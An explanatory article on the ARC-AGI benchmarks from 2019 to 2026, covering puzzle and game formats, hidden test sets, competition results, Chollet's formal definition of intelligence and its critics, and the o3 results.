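# The ARC-AGI Benchmarks, 2019 to 2026: What Each Version Changed and What the Prizes Reward

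## The tests, their makers and how a puzzle works

ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of tests of whether a machine can work out an unfamiliar rule from very little evidence. "Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means a machine with abilities as broad as a person's. Each version is a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a fixed way of scoring, so that people can compare systems. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google and already known for Keras, a software library for building neural networks, published the first version in 2019 with the paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system picks up a new skill, so he looked for problems that ordinary people find easy and that no amount of prior study would help with. The first two versions are puzzles on coloured grids,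 and the third, from March 2026, is a collection of small video games without instructions. Since 2024 a non-profit, the ARC Prize Foundation, has run the tests and a yearly competition on them.

*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, the second version, in the competition results of 4 December 2026. The winner, Yi-Chia Chen, scored 91.25%. On ARC-AGI-3 the best competition entry scored 72.56%, while OpenAI's commercial model GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the memory features OpenAI built for it and 70.3% with only its own written notes.

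### One puzzle, worked through

Each grid puzzle is called a task. It begins with a few solved examples, typically two to five, each pairing an input grid with the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver must then produce the output for a new input. Grids go up to 30 by 30 cells and use at most ten colours, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper that introduced the second version.

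Here is an invented task, smaller and easier than most real ones. Every grid is three cells wide and four cells high, and black cells are empty.

In the first example, the input has one blue cell at the top of the left column, and the output has it at the bottom of that column. In the second example, the input has a red cell at the top of the right column and a grey cell in the third row of the same column, with an empty cell beneath the grey one. In the output, the red cell has moved down one row and is directly above the grey cell, which has not moved.

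The rule is that coloured cells fall until something stops them, and grey cells do not move. Finding it takes both examples, because the first also fits "move the cell to the bottom row" and "move the cell down three", and the second rules those out.

In the test grid, the left column has a yellow cell at the top and a grey cell at the bottom. The middle column has a green cell at the top and a blue cell directly under it. The right column is empty. The yellow cell falls to the third row and rests on the grey cell. The blue cell falls to the bottom of the middle column, and the green cell lands on top of it. In the answer, the top two rows are empty, the third row is yellow, green, black, and the fourth is grey, blue, black.

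The test's middle column has two coloured cells, green and blue, whereas neither example has more than one in any column. A program that dropped each cell separately, checking only for grey obstacles, would reproduce both examples but put green and blue in the same place in the test. A person is unlikely to do that, because people expect solid things to stack. Chollet calls such expectations Core Knowledge priors. They are basic notions of objects, counting, simple geometry and agents with goals, which psychologists such as Elizabeth Spelke think people have from very early in life. The designers try to build every task from these notions alone. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series* points out that a task containing English words would handicap people who don't read English and machines not trained on English text.

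ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* requires a pixel-perfect output, so an answer with eleven of its twelve cells correct gets no credit. On ARC-AGI-2, both people and machines get two attempts. A machine normally receives the puzzle as lists of whole numbers instead of a picture, with each colour arbitrarily assigned a number. With black as 0, blue as 1, green as 3, yellow as 4 and grey as 5, the four rows of the answer above are 0 0 0, 0 0 0, 4 3 0 and 5 1 0, and it is much harder to see anything falling in these numbers than in the picture.

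An ARC-AGI-3 game, which the Foundation's technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls an "environment", is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player can only press one of a few keys, click on a cell or undo. No instructions explain what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player starts by trying moves and seeing what changes. Each completed level leads to a harder one that builds on what the player has already worked out. The screen changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

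### Models and harnesses

Most of the systems that now take these tests are built around a language model, a program trained on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. The model answers a question by producing a likely continuation of it. Models that do this in a single pass scored below 5% on the first version of ARC, according to ARC Prize, and in March 2026 the Foundation found that the newest of them still performed poorly.

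A reasoning model is a language model further trained to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. This training made a large difference on ARC. In December 2024 OpenAI showed an experimental reasoning model, o3-preview, which scored 75% on ARC-AGI-1 and 87% with more computing power, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*.

A model by itself only turns an input into an output. To play a game, it needs a harness, which is ordinary software that shows it the current screen, keeps a record of earlier moves and turns its reply into a key press. For the grid puzzles, ARC Prize uses almost no harness. The model gets the task and returns a grid, without tools. For the games, ARC Prize uses two harnesses and reports their results separately. The Standard harness is minimal and the same for every company, and it carries forward only the notes that the model writes for itself.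 The Provider Adapter harness uses the model maker's own features for preserving earlier reasoning between moves. GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores come from these two harnesses, and the choice of harness can also change how models rank. Under the Standard harness, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led in December 2026 with 81.2%.

### Why some tasks stay secret

Anyone can download a large share of the ARC tasks. This helps researchers but makes scores on those tasks less reliable, because a model may have overfitted to them. An overfitted model has learned the particulars of its training problems and little that carries over to new ones, like a student who has memorized last year's exam answers. To demonstrate the problem, the Foundation released a program that scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying recorded human moves but would be useless on any other game.

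The remedy is to score systems on tasks their developers have never seen. This is awkward with commercial models, because they run on their makers' computers and a tester has to send the tasks there. The Foundation therefore keeps two hidden sets and uses one of them to test commercial models.

| Set | Who can see it | What it is for | ARC-AGI-1 tasks | ARC-AGI-2 tasks | ARC-AGI-3 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
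| Public | Everyone | Practice and development | 800 | 1,120 | 25 |
| Semi-private | The Foundation, and model makers' servers during a test | Official scores of commercial models | 100 | 120 | 55 |
| Private | The Foundation and a few trusted partners | Final competition results | 100 | 120 | 55 |

The Foundation requires model makers to agree not to retain data from the semi-private set, but concedes that some may leak over time. It also watches the gap between a system's public and semi-private scores. Developers can easily overfit to the public tasks, so a shrinking gap may mean that the semi-private tasks are leaking.

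"Public" also describes the running standings that entrants can see during the competition, called the public leaderboard. For ARC-AGI-2, these standings are based on the semi-private tasks, so when *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reported 87.22 on the public leaderboard, that score was on hidden puzzles. The final ranking uses the private set.

Public and hidden sets can also differ in difficulty. For ARC-AGI-2, the Foundation matched the difficulty of its public evaluation tasks to that of the hidden ones to within about a percentage point. For ARC-AGI-3, it described the public games as materially easier than the hidden ones in its April 2026 paper, but as harder than the semi-private set in its later testing policy. These conflicting accounts make a score on the public games alone hard to interpret.

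Keeping the test puzzles secret stops a model from reciting memorised answers, but a developer can still generate millions of similar puzzles and train on them until little in the hidden ones is new to the model. The Foundation believes that this has happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether by accident or by design.

### Who runs the tests

Chollet hosted the first competition in 2020 on Kaggle, a Google-owned site for machine-learning contests that scores entrants' code on hidden data. In 2022 and 2023 he worked with Lab42, a Swiss non-profit AI research laboratory, which held two contests called ARCathon. In 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize 2024, which offered more than $1 million. The ARC Prize Foundation says the two men founded it in April 2024, but according to ARC Prize's published history, the competition became a non-profit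 foundation only in 2025. Greg Kamradt is the Foundation's president. "ARC Prize" is the name of the competition and also common shorthand for the Foundation.

Chollet originally called the test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. The name changed to ARC-AGI around the time the prize went public on 11 June 2024, and the new name appears in the title of a post that ARC Prize dates to 21 June. The "1" was added later, once there was a second version. Older papers on "ARC" and newer ones on "ARC-AGI-1" are about the same benchmark.

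The Foundation is funded by donations, some of them from AI companies whose models it tests. It says that sponsors get no access to hidden tasks and no say over what it publishes or when, and that staff and board members with a personal interest in a company stay out of decisions about that company. Three outside academics, Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra, review the testing methods, but not each result. Outsiders can watch move-by-move replays of ARC-AGI-3 runs and read models' answers to the public puzzles, but they cannot inspect the hidden tasks, so for those they have to trust the Foundation's reported results.

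### The competitions year by year

The table below covers only competition entries, which are tested separately from commercial models. ARC Prize's 2026 rules require entries to run without internet access and entrants to publish their code, which excludes models such as GPT and Claude that people can reach only through a company's servers. The figures for 2020 to 2025 come from the Foundation's history and its ARC-AGI-3 paper, and those for 2026 come from Faisal.

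| Year | Release or competition | Version tested | Teams | Winning score on the private set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Chollet publishes ARC | ARC-AGI-1 | – | No competition |
| 2020 | Kaggle Abstraction and Reasoning Challenge | ARC-AGI-1 | 913 | About 20% |
| 2022 | Lab42's first ARCathon | ARC-AGI-1 | 118 | Not given |
| 2023 | Lab42's second ARCathon | ARC-AGI-1 | Over 265 | 30% |
| 2024 | ARC Prize 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1,430 | 53.5% |
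| 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 released; ARC Prize 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 1,455 | 24% |
| 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 released; ARC Prize 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 | 8,466 across both | 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2; 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 |

The fall from 53.5% to 24% between 2024 and 2025 reflects a harder test. People need about 30 seconds for an average ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-2. The two figures for 2026 also measure different things. The ARC-AGI-2 score is the share of puzzles solved, but the ARC-AGI-3 score also depends on how many moves the system needed compared with a person, so 72.56% does not mean that the winner finished 72.56% of the games.

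The competition's Grand Prize required a score of 85%, which nobody reached in 2024 or 2025. The rise from 24% to 91.25% on the same benchmark took one year. Commercial models improved even faster on the games in ARC-AGI-3, where the best of them scored 0.5% when the Foundation released the benchmark in March 2026.

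## The definition of intelligence behind the tests

Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* begins by criticizing how AI researchers had judged their progress. They would pick a task that takes intelligence in a person, such as chess, and build a machine that did it well. A person's skill at chess is evidence of a wider ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing the game and a strong player has had to learn it in a limited number of hours. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, offers no such evidence, because its engineers supplied its chess knowledge and fast search, and it could play nothing else. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two AI theorists, had already noted in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) that Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

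DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) learned Go from only the rules by playing millions of games against itself, far more than a person could play in a lifetime. Chollet argues that developers can produce skill at any single task by building in knowledge or supplying data. With an endless supply of recorded situations, a program could play well by looking up the most similar one and repeating the answer, but it could not handle anything outside its records.

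Chollet therefore defines the intelligence of a system as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given what the system knew beforehand (priors), how much practice it got (experience) and how much the final test differed from the practice (generalisation difficulty).

### The parts of the definition

Chollet distinguishes a skill program, which takes in a situation and returns a response, from an intelligent system, which produces skill programs. During training, the intelligent system sees situations, tries responses and gets feedback. It then outputs a final skill program, which is evaluated without the system's involvement. In the falling-cells puzzle of the previous section, the skill program is the rule itself, and the intelligent system is the person or machine that worked it out. On this view, most of the intelligence behind Deep Blue belonged to its engineers.

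The scope is the set of tasks on which the system is measured. Chollet measures the other quantities in units of algorithmic (Kolmogorov) complexity. The complexity of a string, H(s), is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short loop prints them, while a long random string has high complexity because no program much shorter than the string can output it. H(s | t) is the length of the shortest program that outputs s when given t, so it measures how much of the information needed to produce s is missing from t.

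Now take a task T and a skill level θ that counts as good enough. Call the shortest skill program that reaches this level Sol. The priors are the share of Sol that the system has before training starts:

$$P_{IS,T} = \frac{H(Sol) - H(Sol \mid IS_0)}{H(Sol)}$$

Here IS₀ is the intelligent system in its initial state. Experience is the information about Sol that the training data offer and the system lacks at that moment, summed over all steps t of the training and divided by the same length:

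$$E_{IS,T,C} = \frac{1}{H(Sol)} \sum_t \left[ H(Sol \mid IS_t) - H(Sol \mid IS_t, data_t) \right]$$

C stands for the curriculum, the particular course of training. Data that tell the system nothing new cost it nothing, however many there are.

Generalisation difficulty compares Sol with the shortest program that does perfectly on the training situations alone:

$$GD_{T,C} = \frac{H(Sol \mid TrainSol)}{H(Sol)}$$

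The examples in the falling-cells puzzle don't show that coloured cells stack, which a solver needs to know for the test. If the full rule took 100 bits to write down and the stacking part took 20 of those, the generalisation difficulty would be 0.2. A value near 0 means practice already covers the test, and a value near 1 means it hardly helps.

Put together, the intelligence of a system over a scope is

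$$I_{IS,scope} = \underset{T \in scope}{\mathrm{Avg}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} P_C \cdot \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_{IS,T} + E_{IS,T,C}} \right]$$

For each task, the formula takes every course of training that brings the system to the required skill and divides the generalisation difficulty by priors plus experience. It averages these results, weighting each by the course's probability, P_C. It then multiplies that average by the skill level and by a weight ω for how much the task matters, and averages the products over all the tasks in the scope.

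Nobody can compute this number. Proving that a program is the shortest for its job means ruling out every shorter program, some of which keep running with no general way to tell whether they will ever stop. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, gives a short proof that no computable function stays within a fixed error of H. Chollet uses the formula as a guide to what a good test has to control.

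### Two systems with the same skill

To illustrate the ranking with made-up numbers, suppose two systems learn the same board game to the same standard, and the shortest program that plays at that standard is 1,000 bits long. The generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for both, the value of the skill is 1, and each system has only one possible course of training.

The Specialist starts with 600 of the 1,000 bits, because its developers programmed in good openings and a way of judging positions. It learns slowly, and in its training games it encounters 2,400 bits of information that it lacks at the time. The Newcomer starts with 100 bits, little more than the idea of pieces and turns, and acquires the rest from 1,100 bits of experience.

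| | Priors | Experience | Priors + experience | Difficulty divided by the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 0.6 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| Newcomer | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The two would tie in a tournament, but the Newcomer's score under the definition is two and a half times as high. Experience can exceed 1, even though the whole solution is only 1,000 bits, because information that a system fails to learn counts again the next time it appears. The Specialist scores lower mostly because of this repeated counting.

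If a system learned everything at the first showing, its priors and experience would add up to 1 however they were split. Built-in knowledge therefore lowers the score no more than perfectly used practice does, and a program with the entire game written in would score 0.6 and beat the Newcomer. Only the scope, meaning the full set of tasks, keeps that program from beating the Newcomer overall. The written-in game doesn't help on the next task, so the program never reaches the required skill and the task adds nothing to its average. The definition therefore depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and on developers not knowing them in advance.

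### Degrees of generalisation

Chollet grades generalisation by how far a new situation lies from anything the system or its makers prepared for. A program that sorts lists, or plays noughts and crosses from a complete table of positions, does not generalise, because its makers have accounted for every situation it can meet. Local generalisation means handling new instances of a familiar task, as when an image classifier tells cats from dogs in new photographs. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations that the makers did not foresee. Chollet's examples are a car that drives itself anywhere and a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Extreme generalisation means handling new tasks that share only abstract features with anything met before, and in 2019 he said living things were the only examples.

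Chollet also asks for developer-aware generalisation, in which a situation is new to both the system and its developer, because a developer who already knows the situation can build in the answer. This requirement matters more for ARC than the grades do. The Foundation still appeals to developer-aware generalisation when it tests commercial models that nobody has specially prepared. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper compares these models to a person walking into the testing centre for the first time.

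### Why human priors

If priors count, a comparison between a person and a machine is fair only when both start from the same knowledge. Chollet thinks it would be a mistake to avoid this problem by testing over every possible task. The "no free lunch" theorems of David Wolpert and William Macready show that, averaged over all possible problems, every optimisation method does equally well. Any system that does well on some problems, including a person, must therefore do worse on others. For example, people can find a nearly shortest route through a set of points almost at a glance, but they are bad at finding the longest one. Chollet concludes that researchers should aim at "a specifically human-like form of intelligence" and measure it over tasks that matter to people.

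The Core Knowledge priors are the shared starting point. The abstract of a 2007 paper by Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, which Gurevich quotes, proposes four systems, for objects, actions, number and space, and perhaps a fifth for social partners. Chollet's version is more detailed. For example, objects hold together, persist and influence each other by contact, and geometry includes symmetry, rotation and the difference between inside and outside. If a test assumes only these notions, schooling and culture give people no advantage, and developers have an explicit list of what they may fairly build into their systems.

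The *ARC-AGI-3* paper lists basic physics as a separate Core Knowledge prior, with gravity, momentum and bouncing as examples, but infants seem to learn that things fall later than they learn that solid things block each other. In *Origins of Knowledge* (1992), Spelke and three colleagues showed infants a few months old a ball dropping behind a screen and then removed the screen. The infants looked longer, a sign of surprise, when the ball seemed to have passed through a solid surface, but not when it rested on nothing in mid-air. This makes no difference to adult test-takers, who all know that things fall, but it means that "core" has come to stand for what every adult knows, which is a looser standard than what infants seem to know.

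### What the puzzles keep and what they drop

The 2019 puzzles follow much of the theory. Each has its own rule and only a few examples, the designers assume only Core Knowledge, and the tasks that decide the score are hidden. But the score is the percentage of tasks solved. It leaves out the weights ω, and nobody calculates generalisation difficulty, priors or experience for any test-taker.

The design is meant to hold the denominator constant so that nobody needs to measure it. If all test-takers have roughly the same priors, see the same few examples and have never practised, differences in their scores reflect differences in efficiency. This no longer holds when a model has practised on similar puzzles, because it already knows much of the solution and its score measures the kind of skill Chollet said developers could "buy". If the Foundation is right that this has happened to the first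 two versions, their scores no longer measure intelligence as he defined it.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC research, found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by more than three orders of magnitude, and took this as support for Chollet's framework. But that figure comes from an analysis of cost, whereas the 2019 formula counts information. Chollet discussed measuring efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk, but left them out of the formula. ARC-AGI-3 moves closer to the theory by counting a player's actions, which the Foundation treats as a combined stand-in for data, time, computation and risk. The Foundation's definition of AGI has also become more demanding, and now requires a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

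To make sure two games were different enough, the designers used a check that resembles the complexity measure. They tested whether a single program could solve both games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together. If it could, the games were probably too alike. This is a crude, computable way to estimate how much of one solution is already present in another.

In 2019 Chollet listed his test's weaknesses. He had no measure of how hard it was to generalise to the hidden puzzles, so the top of the fraction was also unknown. He had not established the test's validity, the psychologist's term for whether a score predicts performance at anything else. The set of 1,000 tasks might be too small or too repetitive, which would allow shortcuts. The questions were closed and marked all or nothing, whereas people usually solve problems by trying things and seeing what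 happens. Psychologists might also not understand Core Knowledge well enough, or the puzzles might not capture it faithfully.

For the marking problem, he suggested an interactive test in which the solver could ask for more examples but would lose points for them. Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) built one in *Continual-ARC*. Their solver starts with only an input grid. Each requested example or wrong answer uses one point, and failing the puzzle uses the full budget of 16, so a puzzle solved with four points uses 25% of the budget. They also run each system with its memory wiped before every puzzle, a practical way to take priors out of the comparison by separating what the system learned along the way from what it could do at the outset.

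Lenton and colleagues found differences that a plain percentage can hide. After a run of 200 puzzle instances, a small model whose weights they had adjusted to imitate a stronger model's moves spent 29% less of the budget on unfamiliar puzzles than the same model without memory. Systems that kept notes or stored programs but did not change their weights saved little or nothing on unfamiliar puzzles, although some did well on puzzles whose rules they had met before. The researchers point out that ARC measures learning only once, within a single puzzle or game, so it cannot show whether a solver gets better at learning.

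### Objections to the theory

Algorithmic complexity depends on the programming language used. Changing the language shifts every value of H by at most a constant, which theorists usually ignore, but Chollet's quantities are ratios, and a constant can change a ratio greatly. Gurevich imagines a task with a generalisation difficulty of 1 bit over 100 bits, or 0.01. In a language where everything takes a million bits more, the same task has a difficulty of 1,000,001 over 1,000,100, which is practically 1. Gurevich accepts in principle that one could fix a simple language in advance. The problem is worse for ARC than for large problems, because the rule of a grid puzzle is short and even a modest constant is large by comparison. But the tests never use H, so the problem affects only the formula. Gurevich also notes that Chollet proves no theorems with the formula, and thinks the approach never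 really depended on the mathematics.

Legg and Hutter's rival measure has the same weakness. They define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and score an agent π as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

V is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, and K is again algorithmic complexity, so each extra bit needed to describe an environment halves its weight. The sum runs over every computable environment whose total reward has a fixed limit. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the score is "entirely subjective" because it depends on the choice of reference machine. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that environments of at most 100 bits almost completely determine the score, although nearly all environments are more complex than that. Chollet avoids this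 by choosing the scope by hand, which means giving up any claim to a measure that is neutral between species and machines.

Deep Blue scores very low on both definitions, but they treat resources differently. Legg and Hutter consider it wrong, or at best superfluous, to include limited resources in a definition of intelligence. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems like a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. This is a good argument against counting brain tissue or computing power, but Chollet's formula counts data and built-in knowledge instead. The two definitions treat data similarly, since an agent that learns quickly starts collecting reward sooner and so scores higher on Legg and Hutter's measure too. They differ on built-in knowledge, for which Legg and Hutter's measure gives an agent full credit. That suits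 someone who wants to know what a machine can do, but Chollet's measure is more useful for judging how the machine will handle a problem its makers never thought of.

Other researchers have tried to make the universal approach practical. Legg (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledged that building a test from it was not straightforward. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe had proposed one in 2010, using a version of complexity that is computable because it takes a program's running time into account. In 2011, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues tried a test of this kind on people and on Q-learning, a simple trial-and-error algorithm, and the two scored about the same. It is much more likely that the sampled environments missed most of what people are good at than that Q-learning is as intelligent as a person. This supports Chollet's decision to start from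 human priors and human tasks.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects to defining intelligence as learning efficiency. Many studies find that children learn better than adults, so Chen argues that on this definition people would become less intelligent as they grow up. That is less absurd than Chen suggests, because psychologists have long distinguished fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems, from accumulated knowledge, and fluid intelligence does decline over adult life. Chen also says that Chollet assumes unlimited data, but Chollet's formula puts data in the denominator. Another of Chen's objections is harder to answer. One student may reach 90% mastery quickly and then stall, while another starts slowly and overtakes the first near the top. The formula can rank them only after somebody has chosen the skill level θ, and a different choice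 can reverse the order. Chollet also gives a version of the formula for the highest skill a system can reach, but using that version is also a choice.

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award in 2010, raised a more basic doubt when Gurevich asked him about the definition. Chollet has a model, Valiant replied, but what real-world phenomenon does it correspond to? *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns more concretely that the benchmark may measure aptitude at one class of abstract puzzle. The 2019 definition doesn't mention coloured grids, and any tasks new to both the machine and its maker would suit it equally well. The objection is therefore stronger against the tests than against the theory. ARC-AGI-3 answers only part of it, because it replaces the puzzles with games but keeps the coloured cells and the Core Knowledge priors.

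## ARC-AGI-1: the puzzle set of 2019 and how it was solved

Chollet made most of the 1,000 tasks in the first ARC by hand. A program could have generated millions of tasks, but a human-written program would probably be simple, and anyone who worked out how it made the tasks could solve the whole test without any general ability. Handmade tasks vary more, but there are fewer of them.

The format is close to Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s in which people work out what completes a pattern. An ARC solver has no answer choices and must construct the whole output grid, including its height and width. A task has 3.3 solved examples on average. Most tasks have one test grid, and a few have two or three. A grid can be as small as a single cell, and the median is 9 cells high and 10 wide. Tasks that involve counting use numbers below about ten.

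The training set has 400 tasks, which are easier than the rest. Chollet assumed that solvers would have all of them, either for practice or so that a program could learn the Core Knowledge priors. The public evaluation set has another 400 tasks, and he kept the remaining 200 private. The Foundation introduced the semi-private set in 2024.

To check that the tasks were solvable, three people with high IQs tried them independently, and each task was solved by at least one of them. This does not show that most people would solve them.

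Chollet's rules gave solvers three attempts at each test grid, to allow for slips and slightly ambiguous examples. After each attempt, the solver learned only whether the answer was right. ARC Prize 2024 cut the number of attempts to two, which is still the limit. In 2019 a task counted only if the solver got all its test grids right. The Foundation now seems to give partial credit. Its scores on the 100 semi-private tasks include figures such as 98.5%, which would be impossible if only whole tasks counted.

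Chollet thought no existing machine-learning method, including deep learning, could make real progress on the set. He expected a solver to search for small programs that reproduced the examples. He also thought a system as good as a person at ARC could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called these claims highly speculative.

### Why larger language models hardly improved

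Between 2020 and 2024, AI companies trained much larger language models on much more text. The models' scores rose quickly on many other tests but barely moved on ARC. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, GPT-4 was still near zero, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The winner of the 2020 competition, a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations, had scored about 20%.

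ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model of the same kind as GPT-4o, scored 14% on the semi-private tasks with a simple prompt, almost three times GPT-4o's score. Scores for such models did plateau, but at a slightly higher level than the Foundation's usual summary suggests. The table combines these results with those for OpenAI's first reasoning models, from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

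| System | Semi-private | Public evaluation | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o writing programs (Ryan Greenblatt) | 43% | 42% | – |
| o1-preview | 18% | 21.2% | 4.2 |
| Winner of the 2020 competition | 17% | 39% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14% | 21% | 0.3 |
| o1-mini | 9.5% | 12.8% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o | 5% | 9% | 0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.5% | 8% | 1.1 |

Chollet's explanation is that a language model stores a vast number of small routines learned from human writing. A prompt calls up the routine that fits it best, and the model applies that routine to the input. A larger model trained on more text has more routines, but a new puzzle needs a new combination of them, and a model that answers in a single pass has no chance to build and test one. In the falling-cells puzzle, for example, a model might well have a routine for making things fall and still put the green and blue cells in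 the same place.

Exact-match scoring probably explains some of the low scores too. The median grid has about 90 cells. A model that gets each cell right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would produce a perfect 90-cell grid only about 40% of the time and a perfect 30-by-30 grid about once in 8,500 tries. A model could therefore improve a good deal at the puzzles before its score rose much.

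Ryan Greenblatt, an engineer at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised GPT-4o's score on the semi-private tasks from 5%, when it answered directly, to 43%. His system had the model write 2,048 programs for each puzzle, ran them on the solved examples and used the results to choose which answers to submit. GPT-4o could therefore solve many more of these puzzles than its direct score suggested, once its guesses could be checked and it could write programs instead of copying out grids cell by cell.

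The accuracy of Greenblatt's method rose by a roughly constant amount each time he doubled the number of programs, and ARC Prize estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per task. If "beating" means reaching the 85% that the Grand Prize required, that estimate implies a gain of a little under three percentage points per doubling.

### o1-preview and longer thinking

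OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024. It did no better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public tasks, and its lead of four tasks out of 100 on the semi-private set is too small to rank the two models. It was also much slower, though ARC Prize's figures are inconsistent about how much. It took 14 times as long as Claude based on the average times per task, but 140 times as long based on the total running times for the 400 public tasks, which were 70 hours for o1-preview and 30 minutes for Claude.

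o1's modest score was a surprise because the model had done very well on difficult mathematics and programming contests. ARC Prize argued that OpenAI had taught o1 to reproduce familiar patterns of reasoning, whereas earlier models reproduced familiar answers, so it would do well on problems that fit a known pattern but struggle with those that needed a new kind of reasoning. ARC Prize concluded that artificial general intelligence still needed new ideas.

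It also concluded that a single score means little unless the cost is reported too, because a reasoning model's accuracy rises with the amount of computing it does on each question. OpenAI had fixed that amount for o1 and did not let developers change it.

### The o3 result of December 2024

The Foundation presented its results for o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, on 20 December 2024 in a broadcast with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its head of research, Mark Chen. At OpenAI's direction, the Foundation had tested o3 with two amounts of computing. The model made 6 separate attempts, or samples, at each task with the smaller amount and 1,024 with the larger.

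| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million |
| Semi-private, 100 tasks | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion |
| Public evaluation, 400 tasks | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million |
| Public evaluation, 400 tasks | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion |

Models read and write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. On the semi-private tasks, o3 used about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs, so the 172-fold increase in computing came from more tries at each puzzle, not longer thinking per try.

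At the prices ARC Prize now uses, the cheaper semi-private run cost $2,680, or about $26 per task, and the expensive one cost $456,000, or $4,560 per task. Each additional puzzle the expensive run solved cost roughly $38,000. The Foundation had paid people about $5 per task.

These prices are estimates, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize has recalculated the costs twice, in March 2025 using the price of OpenAI's o1-pro and in December 2025 using o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. The choice of price matters because the Foundation ranked the 75.7% score first on its public leaderboard on the grounds that the run had cost less than the $10,000 limit. One row of its cost table still seems to use the March price of about $600 per million tokens, at which the run would have cost about $20,000. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* still lists only systems that cost less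 than $10,000 to run.

In the announcement, quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He did not think o3 was AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. Even in the expensive run, it left about 9% of the public evaluation tasks unsolved.

Chollet guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning, probably with another model judging which ones look promising. This resembles the program search he had recommended in 2019, with two differences. o3's plans are in ordinary language, so nobody can run them on the examples to check them, as Greenblatt's system did with code. And o3 depended on examples of reasoning that people had written or labelled, so it could not learn the skill by itself as AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned board games. The gain from 1,024 samples fits this account,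 but it would also fit a much simpler procedure, such as producing many answers and submitting the most common ones.

Chollet also wrote that o3 "proves that architecture is everything", but he could not have known this, since he admitted in the same post that he could only speculate about how the model worked. His claim that training ever larger models on more text would not have produced this score was better supported. In September the Foundation had said that o1 did not depart from fitting a curve to data, but in December Chollet credited the whole o series with overcoming that limitation. If o3 was mostly o1's method with more training and more computation, the September assessment had underrated the method.

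The model OpenAI released as o3 in April 2025 scored lower. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that it scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. At the high setting it answered only 37 of the 100 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but ARC Prize left that score off its leaderboard because the first answers returned tended to be for easier tasks.

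OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model from the one in the December test, which the Foundation now calls o3-preview. The released o3 could process images, had less computing power per question, and was trained further for chat and other product uses. OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC tasks, although the training data probably included some of them, since they are on the public internet.

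### The dispute over o3's practice

OpenAI had told the Foundation that it trained o3-preview on 75% of the public training set, or 300 of the 400 easier tasks, and gave no details. In its April post, ARC Prize described this as 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. Taken literally, that would include at least 200 of the public evaluation tasks, which would make o3-preview's scores on that set worthless. The December wording, which refers to the public training set, is more specific and probably correct. On either reading, the semi-private tasks were still new to the model.

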